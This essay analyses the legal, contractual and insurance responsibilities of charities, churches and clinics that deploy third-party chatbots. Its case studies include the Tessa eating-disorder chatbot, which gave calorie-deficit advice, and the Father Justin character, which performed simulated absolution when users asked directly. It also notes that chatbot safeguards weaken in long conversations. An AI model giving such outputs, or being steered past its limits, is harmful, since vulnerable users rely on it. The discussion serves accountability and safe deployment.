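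Several US states still give charities some immunity from lawsuits. In New Jersey, the beneficiaries of a religious, charitable or educational nonprofit generally can't sue it for ordinary negligence. Massachusetts caps most awards against charities at $20,000, or $100,000 for medical care, when the harm came from their charitable work. If the tenant had lost $30,000 because of a housing charity's chatbot, she would recover at most $20,000 in Massachusetts and probably nothing in New Jersey.

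Under the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, an unpaid volunteer for a nonprofit isn't personally liable for ordinary negligence while acting within her role, though she can be liable for gross negligence. The Act leaves the organisation's liability unchanged. In a state with charitable immunity, the tenant might therefore be unable to claim against either the volunteer who uploaded the wrong leaflet or the charity. American product liability law probably wouldn't cover the tenant's financial loss either.

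Protecting volunteers from liability is easier to justify than protecting organisations. A volunteer who fears losing her house may stop volunteering, while a charity can insure against the risk. If the charity is immune, the tenant bears the loss from its mistakes, though the tenant is usually poorer than the charity's donors. Immunity also removes a financial reason for the charity to check the leaflets.

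American churches have a further protection in pastoral work. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The court was reluctant to set a standard of care for religious counselling, partly because beliefs differ so much. A church could argue that a chatbot offering spiritual guidance deserves the same treatment. If a court agreed, people would have no claim in a setting where they may trust the answers most. The argument would be much weaker if the chatbot gave medical or legal information.

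### Controllers and processors of personal data

Data protection law imposes duties on organisations even if nobody has suffered a loss. Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. Organisations that make these decisions together are *joint controllers*.

The housing charity is a controller under the GDPR because it decided to offer a chatbot and invite tenants to describe their problems. It must have a lawful reason to use their data, tell them what happens to it, and answer requests for copies. It may use only processors that provide sufficient guarantees of security and compliance. A congregation with an online form for prayer requests has stricter duties, because the GDPR gives extra protection to information about health and religious belief.

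In three cases, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisations could be controllers even though another party held the data. All three concerned an older directive, but the GDPR kept essentially the same definition of a controller.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a Facebook page. Facebook put cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience, but the company never saw the underlying data. The court held that using someone else's platform didn't excuse the company from data protection law. It was jointly responsible with Facebook because it had created the page and could choose the criteria for the statistics.

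*Jehovan todistajat* (2018) concerned notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took during door-to-door preaching, including people's names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances. The case did not involve software. The court held that the religious community could be a joint controller with its members because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, even if it had not seen the notes or given written instructions about them.

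In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop added Facebook's "Like" button to its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had a Facebook account. The court held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending it, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

The court said in these cases that joint responsibility isn't necessarily equal. The parties may be involved at different stages and to different degrees. The organisations also differed in what they could do afterwards.

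| Organisation | What it controlled | What it could do after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Education company | Whether to have a page, and the criteria for its statistics | Tell visitors about the data collection, accept Facebook's standard agreement, or close the page. It couldn't turn off the collection. |
| Religious community | How members organised their preaching | Change its guidance, train members to ask for consent, or tell them to stop taking notes |
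| Clothes shop | Whether the button loaded on its website | Remove the button, or load it only after a visitor agreed |

The shop and the religious community had practical ways to comply because they were responsible for something they controlled. The education company had much worse options. After the ruling, Facebook published an agreement accepting primary responsibility for the statistics, but page owners couldn't negotiate the terms or check what Facebook did.

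The regulator could also act against the weaker party, even though responsibility was unequal. The data protection authority in Schleswig-Holstein had ordered the company to close its Facebook page in 2011. In 2019 Germany's highest administrative court held that the authority could pursue the company instead of Facebook, because action against Facebook would have been slower and less certain. A lower court upheld the original order in 2021. In 2025 an administrative court in Cologne took a narrower view. It let the German government's press office keep its Facebook page and held that only Meta, Facebook's owner, was responsible for obtaining consent to the cookies.

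Compensation is another exception to unequal shares. Under the GDPR, someone harmed by unlawful processing can claim the full amount from any controller or processor that bears some responsibility for the harm. That organisation can then seek the others' shares from them. A charity can avoid liability only by proving that it wasn't responsible in any way, so even if it played a small part in a data breach, it could have to pay the full amount first.

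### Data roles in generative AI

Many AI companies prefer to call themselves processors, which leaves most of the duties with their customers. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, rejects this as a general rule in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*. The roles depend on who actually influences the processing, whatever the contract says. The developer of a closed model has already chosen its training data, design and safeguards, which determine much of what happens when a customer uses it. The ICO therefore thinks the developer and customer are likely to be joint controllers in many of these cases.

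The regulator received 16 responses to its consultation. Technology companies and trade bodies mostly argued that developers have too little influence over how customers use a model to be controllers at that stage. They also said that a customer who adapts a model has a separate purpose. This fairly describes a bank with its own engineers, but not the housing charity, which can't change how the model handles a tenant's question.

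One trade body objected that the stronger party in a joint arrangement might push its obligations onto the weaker one. The ICO replied that joint controllers don't have to share everything and that their agreement should set out who does what. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because the stronger party usually writes the agreement. The rule that facts override contracts helps the weaker party more. If a platform's terms made the charity responsible for deleting data from servers it can't reach, the charity could argue that the platform controls that step.

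The ICO also rejected the argument that a developer using customers' data to improve its own models is only a processor. The developer is a controller for that use because the purpose is its own, even if customers benefit. The charity still has to find out whether its platform allows this, because it must tell tenants where their data goes. It can check the privacy terms and the settings page, or ask support.

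The ICO's guidance comes from a British regulator, so it doesn't bind the Irish authority or any court, but its reasoning is close to that of the EU cases, which bind Irish courts.

### Relationships of trust and technical control

Some of the charity's duties come from its relationship with the tenant, and others come from control of the software. One way to tell them apart is to ask which duties would stay the same if the charity replaced the chatbot with a temporary agency worker. Those duties come from the relationship.

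| Duty | Same with a temporary worker? | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the service is safe enough for people facing eviction | Yes | The charity and its trustees, if the supplier gives them the facts |
| Keep clients' confidences | Yes | The charity decides what to collect; the platform secures its servers |
| Tell a client about a mistake and help her correct it | Yes | The charity |
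| Measure how often the model misstates a deadline | No | The platform or the model developer |
| Announce a change of model | No | The model developer, then the platform |
| Stop the software from recording more data than the service needs | No | The platform |

Duties based on trust stay with the charity because the tenant chose the charity and has no relationship with its suppliers. She can't compare platforms or read their contracts. Duties based on control make sense only for whoever has it, which is why the Court of Justice limited the clothes shop's responsibility to collecting and sending the data.

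English law goes further for people who depend on an institution for their care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The Supreme Court held that the council's duty to her was non-delegable, meaning that it would be liable for the contractors' negligence even if it had chosen them carefully. The rule applies to children, patients and other especially vulnerable people when an institution hands over part of the care it has undertaken to provide.

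This rule could cover a clinic that let an outside company assess its patients' symptoms. It is unsettled whether buying triage software counts as handing over the assessment, since courts may see the software as equipment rather than a contractor. The rule is less likely to cover the housing charity, because a visitor to its website isn't in its care in the same way as a patient or a pupil.

The distinction between equipment and contractors can seem arbitrary to the injured person, and Parliament has removed it once. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal tool broke and damaged a worker's eye. The manufacturer had been careless, but the employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and couldn't have found the defect, so the House of Lords held that the employer wasn't liable. Parliament reversed the rule for employees in 1969. An employee injured by defective equipment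 can now claim from the employer when the defect was someone else's fault, and the employer can then pursue the maker. Parliament made employers' liability insurance compulsory in the same year, so most employers could afford to pay.

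## What platforms control by design and by contract

An organisation keeps its duties to clients when it buys a chatbot, but it controls little of what the chatbot does. For example, when a charity uses a chatbot to advise tenants, the model developer doesn't know that they are asking about evictions, and the charity can't change how the software answers them. The platform is in a better position than either, because it chooses the model, writes most of the standing instructions and stores the charity's leaflets. It also writes the contract that determines who bears the loss when an answer is wrong.

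### Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot

Tessa began as a chatbot that could send only prewritten replies. A research team wrote its script with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, and ran it on software from X2AI, a company later called Cass. The programme took women at risk of an eating disorder through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and critical comments. The programme was not a treatment, and when the team screened women for a trial, it excluded those who already seemed to have an eating disorder and told them where to find help.

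*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team checked Tessa. Over six months, seven reviewers read transcripts containing up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team replaced most of the cheerful replies with neutral ones and used software that could tell negative comments from positive ones. The reviewers found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments that arrived after 10 March 2020. Reading the transcripts took them at most 60 hours in total, and they could correct the script without the company's help.

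*Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports that the programme also reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women, and may help to prevent eating disorders.

In 2022 Cass changed the software. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, called it a "systems upgrade" that included a new question-and-answer feature, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose answers that nobody had written or approved.

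In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline after more than 20 years and move towards the chatbot Tessa. It later said these were separate decisions. In May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa replied that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot offline on 30 May, less than a day after it received her screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that the charity said Tessa "may have given" harmful information.

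NEDA and Cass disagree about what each of them knew:

| Event | NEDA's account | Cass's account |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 upgrade | Cass never told NEDA, which would not have approved it | NEDA's contract covered the change |
| Advice in October 2022 to eat "healthy" snacks | NEDA passed on a complaint from another charity | The words came from the prewritten script, not from generative AI |
| A bad answer in early 2023 | The chief executive doesn't know which incident Cass means | NEDA reported an answer from the new feature, and Cass dealt with it at once |

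Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, denies that her team wrote the advice about snacks. Futurism reported that NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the Wall Street Journal about the upgrade, "We were not consulted about that." Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without the contract and the messages between the two organisations.

Even if Rauws is right that the contract allowed the upgrade, Cass should have told NEDA about it beforehand. A one-sentence notice, such as "From Monday, Tessa will write some of its own answers", would have let NEDA's experts object. Cass could also have left the feature off until NEDA asked for it.

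NEDA made avoidable mistakes too. The October complaint had shown that Tessa could give dieting advice, yet NEDA promoted the chatbot to people with eating disorders, the group the researchers had excluded from their trial. Maxwell found the fault in one conversation and needed no technical skill, so a NEDA employee who asked the same question would probably have found it too.

### Father Justin and the choice of a character

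In Tessa's case the supplier made the decisive change. Catholic Answers, a media organisation in California, created a different problem for itself in April 2024 when it launched an animated AI character called Father Justin to answer questions about the faith. Its IT director, Chris Costello, said the priest character honoured real priests and had an "authoritative yet approachable" manner, according to Catholic Review. He was confident that users wouldn't mistake it for a human.

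A journalist from The Pillar, a Catholic news site, tested the character. Church Times reported that it answered some questions correctly but also heard a simulated confession, gave a penance and pronounced absolution. On 24 April the organisation's president announced that the character would be called just "Justin" until a lay character was ready.

The software did have a safeguard. *Electric Priest*, in The Lamp, found that in ordinary conversation Father Justin said clearly that it could not forgive sins. But other users simply asked for absolution and received the standard formula. One reported that it had approved of baptism with Gatorade, a sports drink.

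A better filter would have stopped some of these answers, but the character made them much worse, because a figure in clerical dress who recites the words of absolution is imitating a sacrament, while a layman who does so has only made an odd mistake. Catholic Answers did not need an engineer to foresee this, because it knew more about confession than any software company does. It could also correct the mistake by changing the character's name and outfit.

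Catholic Answers has an IT department, but a church without one can make the same choice in a settings menu. Faith Assistant's *AI your way*, a sales page for a church chatbot platform, invites customers to choose the assistant's name, style and tone. The platform could refuse titles such as "Father" or "Dr" for every customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) already forbid customers to imply that an AI holds professional credentials or authorisation, though it isn't clear whether ordination counts. The church would still have to judge whether its members will mistake a chatbot called "Pastor Tom" for the pastor.

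### Controls that work for every customer

A platform can build many safeguards once and switch them on for all its customers. Each leaves some work for the deployer:

| Control | What the platform can do | What remains for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted topics | Block or redirect questions on subjects such as court deadlines or drug doses | Say which subjects are dangerous for its clients, and provide a person to take those questions |
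| Crisis referrals | Detect signs of suicide or abuse and show an emergency number | Check that the number is right for its area, and follow up where it can |
| Tested templates | Write and test a standard set-up for housing advice, clinics or churches | Choose the right template, add local facts and leave the tested parts alone |
| Notice of model changes | Email each customer before a change, in plain language | Read the email and repeat its own spot checks |
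| Version locking | Keep the tested model in place until the next one has passed the same tests | Agree to the date of the change, if it has a choice |
| Log alerts | Flag conversations that contain worrying words or complaints | Read the flagged conversations and contact clients |
| Off switch | Provide a button that stops the chatbot and shows a telephone number instead | Decide when to press it, and answer the telephone |

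The tasks in the last column need knowledge of the clients and some time, but no technical training. For example, NEDA could have suggested "calories" as a word to flag in Tessa's logs, and Cass could have set up the alert.

Alerts are useful only if there are few enough for someone to read. Suppose a charity's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a month and ten of them involve a crisis. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would send the charity about 29 alerts. At five minutes each, reading them would take less than two and a half hours a month. But the filter would miss one person in danger, so the platform should publish the filter's miss rate, and the charity shouldn't present the chatbot as a crisis service.

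Version locking prevents a model from changing without warning, but it also keeps out the developer's corrections. Developers eventually retire old versions, so the platform has to use the delay to test the next one. Locking doesn't help when the platform itself makes the change, as Cass did.

### How far the defaults can be trusted

Defaults work best when the software's replies are tightly constrained. After the corrections of early 2020, the scripted version of Tessa made very few errors because the team had read every reply it could send. But its conversation was rather limited, and the most common problem Chan and colleagues found was that it couldn't respond properly to remarks nobody had anticipated. Its ready-made crisis module, which X2AI supplied to all its customers, started when a user typed certain keywords. Such a module will detect "suicide" but may miss "I don't want to wake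 up tomorrow".

Researchers are still building scripted chatbots for organisations to adopt. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one of these in everyday use, after earlier testing in a research setting. That order is sensible for a template that several charities might share. The researchers surveyed users about their satisfaction, experiences and outcomes. A survey can show whether people found the chatbot helpful, but it is a weaker test of safety than the transcript reviews by Tessa's team, because users may not recognise a harmful answer.

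Generative models understand unexpected remarks much better, but their safeguards depend on how people talk to them. Father Justin stayed within its limits until someone asked directly for absolution. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A platform that tests its crisis referral with single questions could easily miss that weakness, and so could an office manager who tests it with thirty separate questions.

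A default also works only if it stays on. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, as they stood in April 2025, made the customer responsible for choosing the necessary safety settings, and less restrictive settings could require Google's approval. In the charity's case, that customer would be the platform. If the platform passed the choice on through a menu labelled "safety level", the charity would have to guess which level it needed.

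### What supplier contracts say

The published terms of two model developers and two platforms are very similar. The platforms are Gloo, which sells software to churches, and Heidi Health, which sells an AI scribe to clinicians.

| Supplier | Most that a customer can usually recover | What the supplier promises to cover | What the customer promises to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property claims over paid use | Claims over the customer's data and prohibited uses |
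| OpenAI (May 2025 version, since updated) | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Intellectual property claims | Claims over the customer's own applications, content and breaches |
| Gloo | Fees paid in the previous 3 months, or $100 for a free product | Patent and copyright claims over paid products | Any claim relating to the customer's use |
| Heidi Health | Fees for the contract year | No indemnity in its standard terms | Patients' claims over the clinician's acts, and most losses from using the product |

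None of the four agrees to cover a client who receives a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim any warranty that outputs are accurate and require customers to warn their users to check factual statements independently. OpenAI's agreement makes customers solely responsible for judging whether an output is accurate enough for their purpose. Gloo promises to provide its products with "commercially reasonable care and skill" but leaves customers to verify the content.

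These duties are reasonable for a platform with engineers but much harder for its customers, whose contracts contain similar ones. Heidi Health's *Heidi Terms of Use* (2026) requires clinicians to review every note as appropriate before relying on it and to report any incident that could harm a patient. Reporting incidents is useful, and any clinic can do it. But Heidi Health's *Usage Policy* keeps clinicians responsible for errors even when they have used Heidi's own checking tools. The terms of use also forbid acts that would harm the company's reputation, which could make a doctor hesitate before warning other clinics about a fault.

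The clauses on updates would not have helped NEDA. OpenAI agrees to email customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. The upgrade to NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, added a function, so a clause like this wouldn't have required notice. Heidi Health may change its functions at its sole discretion, and Gloo may change a free product without notice.

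Customers with more bargaining power get better terms than the office manager, who can only take the terms offered. In a 2024 agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI accepted that material changes to its policies wouldn't bind the buyer unless the buyer agreed, for instance by starting to use a new service.

### When the cap equals the price

Suppose the charity has to compensate the tenant who lost €30,000, and then tries to recover the money from the platform. The amount it can recover depends on what it paid for its subscription. The charity pays monthly, and the prices here are invented.

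| What the charity pays | Cap at 12 months' fees | Cap at 3 months' fees |
|---|---|---|
| €300 a year | €300 | €75 |
| €75 a year, after a 75% charity discount | €75 | €18.75 |
| Nothing | €0 | €0 |

At full price, the charity recovers at most 1% of the loss. The discount that made the chatbot affordable cuts that maximum by three-quarters. Cass ran Tessa free of charge, so under a cap like Heidi Health's, NEDA could have recovered nothing. Gloo's limit for free products is $100, so a free customer is better protected than one who pays €75 a year. On a literal reading, paying Gloo annually is also a problem for a church, because if it paid in January and claims in June, it has paid nothing in the previous three months.

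The customer must also indemnify the platform, usually without limit. If the tenant sued the platform instead and won €30,000, a clause like Gloo's would require the charity to pay the award and the platform's defence costs. The charity could then owe the platform more than €30,000, whereas the platform would owe the charity €75 for the same error. Colorado voids such clauses for a supplier's own part in illegal discrimination, but that rule wouldn't cover a wrong deadline.

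A low cap also weakens the platform's reason to prevent the error. In the earlier example with invented prices, a €5 test cut the annual chance of a €30,000 loss by 1.5 percentage points, which prevented €450 of expected harm. If the platform never has to pay more than the €300 subscription, the test saves it only €4.50, so a platform that cared only about its legal bills would skip it. Most platforms also care about their reputation, especially after Tessa, but customers can punish a careless supplier only if they hear about its mistakes.

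A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, and it can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the EU's product liability rules. But a tenant with a purely financial loss will usually claim from the charity, and the cap stops the charity from passing the loss on.

### Expert review at two in the morning

Model developers also restrict what customers may do with their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists high-risk uses, including advising individuals on their legal rights, interpreting symptoms, setting triage priorities and ranking rental applications. Before anyone receives such advice or acts on such a decision, a qualified person with the power to change it must review it. The individual must also be told that AI helped to produce it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, but needs a licence only where the law requires one, so an experienced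 housing adviser could qualify.

General information is exempt, so the chatbot may explain that tenants have 14 days to answer an eviction claim. But if a tenant says she received the papers on 3 March and asks for her deadline, a reply of "17 March" applies the rule to her case. That is probably legal advice to an individual, and no adviser is awake to review it. The charity can't control whether a tenant mentions a date, so it can breach the policy without changing anything.

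The platform can prevent this much more easily than the charity. It could instruct the model never to calculate a personal deadline, test whether the instruction works, and send the question to an adviser's inbox for the morning. If the platform only copies the policy into its own terms, the charity has a duty it can't carry out at night and may not know about.

OpenAI's policies instead forbid tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes actions in housing, medicine and other sensitive areas without human review. Everyday housing advice often doesn't require a licence, so the same chatbot might comply with OpenAI's rule on advice but break Anthropic's. Google's 2025 terms banned using the Gemini API in clinical practice. A clinic can't tell which of these rules applies unless it knows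 which model its platform uses.

Organisations that build their own chatbot instead of using a platform take on the platform's responsibilities. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anyone who creates a custom version of ChatGPT is solely responsible, as between them and OpenAI, for its configuration and for the output based on that configuration. A customer who fails to use a relevant safety feature can also lose OpenAI's protection against copyright claims over output. A manager who has never opened the settings page might lose this protection without realising it.

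Lawyers see these policies partly as protection for the supplier, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes them as a way to shift liability to users. But Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specialises in AI, says people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their lawyer. That is a fair expectation of someone who opens ChatGPT at home, but a tenant who reads an answer on a housing charity's website has much better reason to trust it.

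Even so, a qualified person should review advice on which someone's home depends. The developer can state this rule but can't see whether a small organisation three contracts away follows it. The platform can build the review into its software, so that high-risk answers don't go out until a person has approved them.

### Limits on unfair terms

Laws on unfair contract terms protect consumers well, but their protection of small organisations is uneven. The EU's main directive covers only individuals acting outside their trade or profession, so a charity can't rely on it.

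The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, does protect organisations from unfair contract terms, but only terms about data. An unfair term that one enterprise imposes on another isn't binding if it concerns access to data, its use, or liability for breaking data-related duties. Such a term can't, for example, exclude liability for gross negligence. So if the platform carelessly lost the tenants' conversations, the charity might be able to challenge the cap. It probably couldn't do so over a wrong eviction deadline, because the platform's duty to give accurate answers isn't a duty about data. A charity that gives free advice might also have to argue that it counts as an enterprise.

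The Data Act treats a term as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it and failed. A customer who clicks "I agree" without trying to negotiate may therefore lose the protection. The office manager can avoid this by emailing the platform before she subscribes to ask for a higher cap on liability for lost data. The platform will probably refuse, and she should keep the refusal as evidence.

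British law is broader. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other limits in its standard terms must be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL*, a software error made a council overestimate its population and lose about £1.3 million. The supplier's contract capped its liability at £100,000, but the High Court held in 1994 that the cap was unreasonable, partly because the supplier had far greater resources and £50 million of insurance. The Court of Appeal agreed in 1996, though it reduced the damages.

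A small charity in England could use the same arguments, but the council had bought an expensive system for one known task. A judge might well think it reasonable for a supplier that charges £300 a year to refuse a £30,000 risk, and more so if the service is free. The charity's case would be stronger if the platform had advertised its chatbot for legal advice. Foreign law can be another obstacle. Heidi Health's terms specify Delaware law, so a British clinic might first have to argue that the 1977 Act applies.

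The Irish charity is worse off, because Irish law has no equally broad test for service contracts between organisations. German courts examine standard terms in contracts between businesses quite strictly. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but rarely do so for a business customer.

Australia's approach is probably the most useful for small deployers. Its rules on unfair terms cover standard contracts with businesses that have fewer than 100 employees or a turnover below A$10 million. Since November 2023, companies that use unfair terms have also risked large fines. The regulator can bring the case, so a clinic doesn't have to pay for a lawsuit that would cost more than it could recover. Unfairness depends on whether a term creates a significant imbalance and whether the supplier reasonably needs it. A term that makes a clinic indemnify the supplier without limit,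 when the clinic's own claims are capped at one year's fees, would be a good candidate for a challenge.

### Risks that suppliers cannot see

Suppliers reply that they can't price risks they can't see. A model developer charges the same rate whether its model recommends films or sorts patients. Suppose 990 film services each cause €10 of expected harm a year, and ten triage services each cause €10,000. If the developer were liable for all of it and couldn't tell these customers apart, it would have to charge each about €110 a year to cover the harm. The film services would mostly be paying for harm caused by the triage services, and some would leave. A liability cap keeps the price low for everyone and leaves the risk with the customer who knows about it.

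The argument is strong for a developer that sells general access to a model. It is much weaker for Heidi Health, which sells only to clinicians, or for Gloo, whose site describes its customers as churches. The housing charity's platform can also see the eviction leaflets on its own servers. If it still doesn't know what its customers do, it can ask them when they sign up, and charge more for a version that covers legal or medical questions and has a higher cap.

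Developers can also find out more than they do. According to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI stopped requiring customers to get their applications approved in October 2022, and stopped requiring customers to register them in November 2022. It then moved to monitoring for violations. Reviewing every application now would be slow and expensive and would hurt many harmless projects. But OpenAI did stop collecting some of the information it would need to price the risk. The policies in force since November 2026 do require approval for national security and law enforcement uses and for platforms that give others direct access to its models.

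The indemnities for copyright claims also show that suppliers can accept an uncertain risk when customers insist. OpenAI doesn't cap its promise to cover claims over output, although it can't predict what each customer will generate. The comparison is imperfect because copyright risk depends heavily on training data that OpenAI chose, while the harm from a wrong deadline depends on who reads it. A supplier could still make a similar promise for errors in a template that it wrote and tested.

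A small platform has the best excuse for a low liability cap, because it can recover little of the loss from its model developer. Suppose it pays the developer €20,000 a year, and a faulty model update misleads one tenant at each of 400 charities, as in the earlier example, costing them €12 million in total. If a court struck out the platform's cap but left the developer's in place, the platform would owe the charities up to €12 million and could recover only €20,000.

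## Insurance and shared technical help

If the charity has to pay a tenant €30,000 and can recover only €300 from its platform, the rest must come from its reserves or its insurer. The charity also needs someone to run the tests that its own staff can't. Federations, health networks and public bodies can do some of this testing, but there is little evidence yet of how well they do it.

### Which policy pays for which mistake

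Organisations usually buy liability insurance in several parts, each for a particular kind of harm. The table applies four common types to two of the chatbot's mistakes: the advice to bring a barbecue indoors, which poisoned a tenant, and the wrong eviction deadline. The table covers policies that don't mention AI, and their wording varies between insurers.

| Policy | Indoor barbecue | Wrong deadline |
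|---|---|---|
| General liability (injury and property damage) | Probably pays, unless the policy excludes professional advice | Doesn't pay, because the loss is purely financial |
| Professional indemnity (careless advice or services) | May pay, though some policies leave out physical injury | Pays |
| Cyber (data breaches and attacks) | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Trustee indemnity | Pays only for claims against a trustee personally | The same |

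A charity with only general liability and cyber insurance therefore isn't covered if a chatbot or a person gives someone a wrong deadline. Trustee indemnity insurance doesn't cover this either, because it protects the individual trustee rather than the charity or church council, according to Ecclesiastical, a British insurer of churches.

Small organisations often misunderstand cyber insurance too. Markel's *The hidden risks of AI for charities* warns that many charities wrongly assume their general policy includes it. Church Law & Tax's *Navigating Cyberliability Insurance* gives American churches a similar warning and reports that the insurer Church Mutual typically offers cyber limits of $50,000 to $1 million per claim. This insurance would help if a chatbot leaked a tenant's details, but not if it gave her misleading information.

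Until recently, insurers often paid for AI mistakes because nothing in their policies ruled it out. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage where products and completed work are insured separately.

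The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a trained system with the "ability to create content or responses". That includes the charity's chatbot and a clinic's AI scribe. It is less clear whether it includes a model that only scores patients' risk, since an insurer could call the score a response.

The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, however small its part in the work. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does everything else by hand. If that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer may refuse the whole claim.

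Nobody knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Nearly all were for types of insurance that small businesses commonly buy. Rosanes's (2026) headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, treats the second figure as a count of policies, but a filing only allows an insurer to use the wording, so one filing could affect thousands of customers or none.

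A Verisk vice president who helped write the AI exclusion forms didn't know how many insurers were using them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). He argued that insurers without the option to exclude AI might refuse to cover some customers at all. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back because customers may prefer a competitor that still covers AI. No leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the wording.

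The American insurer Berkley has gone much further with an "absolute" exclusion for its professional, directors' and fiduciary policies. The exclusion, reprinted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI "by any person or entity", so the customer can lose cover even when someone else used the AI.

### How a legal duty becomes an unpaid claim

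Suppose the charity has professional indemnity insurance, and an adviser tells a tenant by telephone that she has 28 days to respond to an eviction claim. The insurer pays for the charity's defence and, if the charity loses, compensates the tenant. If the chatbot gives the same answer and the policy has an exclusion like Berkley's, the insurer pays for neither the defence nor the compensation. The charity has €40,000 in reserves. After spending €15,000 on lawyers, it has €25,000 left to pay the €30,000 it owes the tenant.

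Berkley sells these policies in the United States, so the Irish charity wouldn't have this one. But its wording shows how closely an exclusion can follow the duties of a small deployer:

| What Berkley excludes | A matching duty or liability |
|---|---|
| Inadequate policies or training on AI | The EU AI Act's duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| Breach of any legal duty in using AI | An American clinic's duty to make reasonable efforts against discrimination by its tools |
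| Failure to detect content that a third party made with AI | A British charity's accountability for AI material from an outside fundraising company |
| Promises allegedly made by a chatbot | Air Canada's liability for its chatbot's answer about refunds |

Berkley also defines AI in almost the same words as the EU AI Act, since both definitions follow the OECD's. An exclusion written this way would therefore almost certainly apply to a system that brings a deployer under the Act. If lawmakers then give small deployers another duty, they increase what those deployers may owe without increasing the money available to compensate the people they harm.

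A charity can reduce the risk by asking its broker in writing whether its policies cover wrong answers from a chatbot. It also needs to fill in the application form carefully. National Law Review warns that insurers may ask how an organisation uses AI, and that the answers can be out of date by the next renewal. A church that doesn't know its software contains AI could easily answer wrongly, which may give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim.

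### One error and hundreds of claims

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Insurance works best when customers' losses are largely independent, and Lyons explains that AI can turn an isolated mistake into a systematic one, as when a badly calibrated camera system passes an entire faulty production run.

Suppose 4,000 charities buy cover for wrong deadlines, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of a €30,000 claim. The insurer can expect 20 claims a year, costing a total of €600,000, or €150 per charity. If the claims are independent, it will almost never receive more than 35 in a year. Thirty-five claims would cost about €1 million.

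Suppose instead that all the claims come from faulty model updates. Each year there is a 5% chance of an update that misleads one tenant at each of 400 charities. The average cost is still €600,000 a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and €12 million in the other. It has to hold enough money for the bad year or buy insurance of its own, so it must charge more than €150. It also has few past claims to use in estimating the 5%.

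Some insurers do sell cover for these risks. The start-up Armilla, working with the Lloyd's insurance market, offers a dedicated AI policy, and Munich Re has its own products. Lyons compares the change with the arrival of cyber insurance about twenty years ago, when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for it. Rosanes notes that businesses could already buy cyber policies when ISO wrote its cyber exclusions, whereas in the summer of 2026 they could not buy an *admitted* AI product. Admitted insurers hold a state licence, and a state guarantee fund normally protects their customers if the insurer fails.

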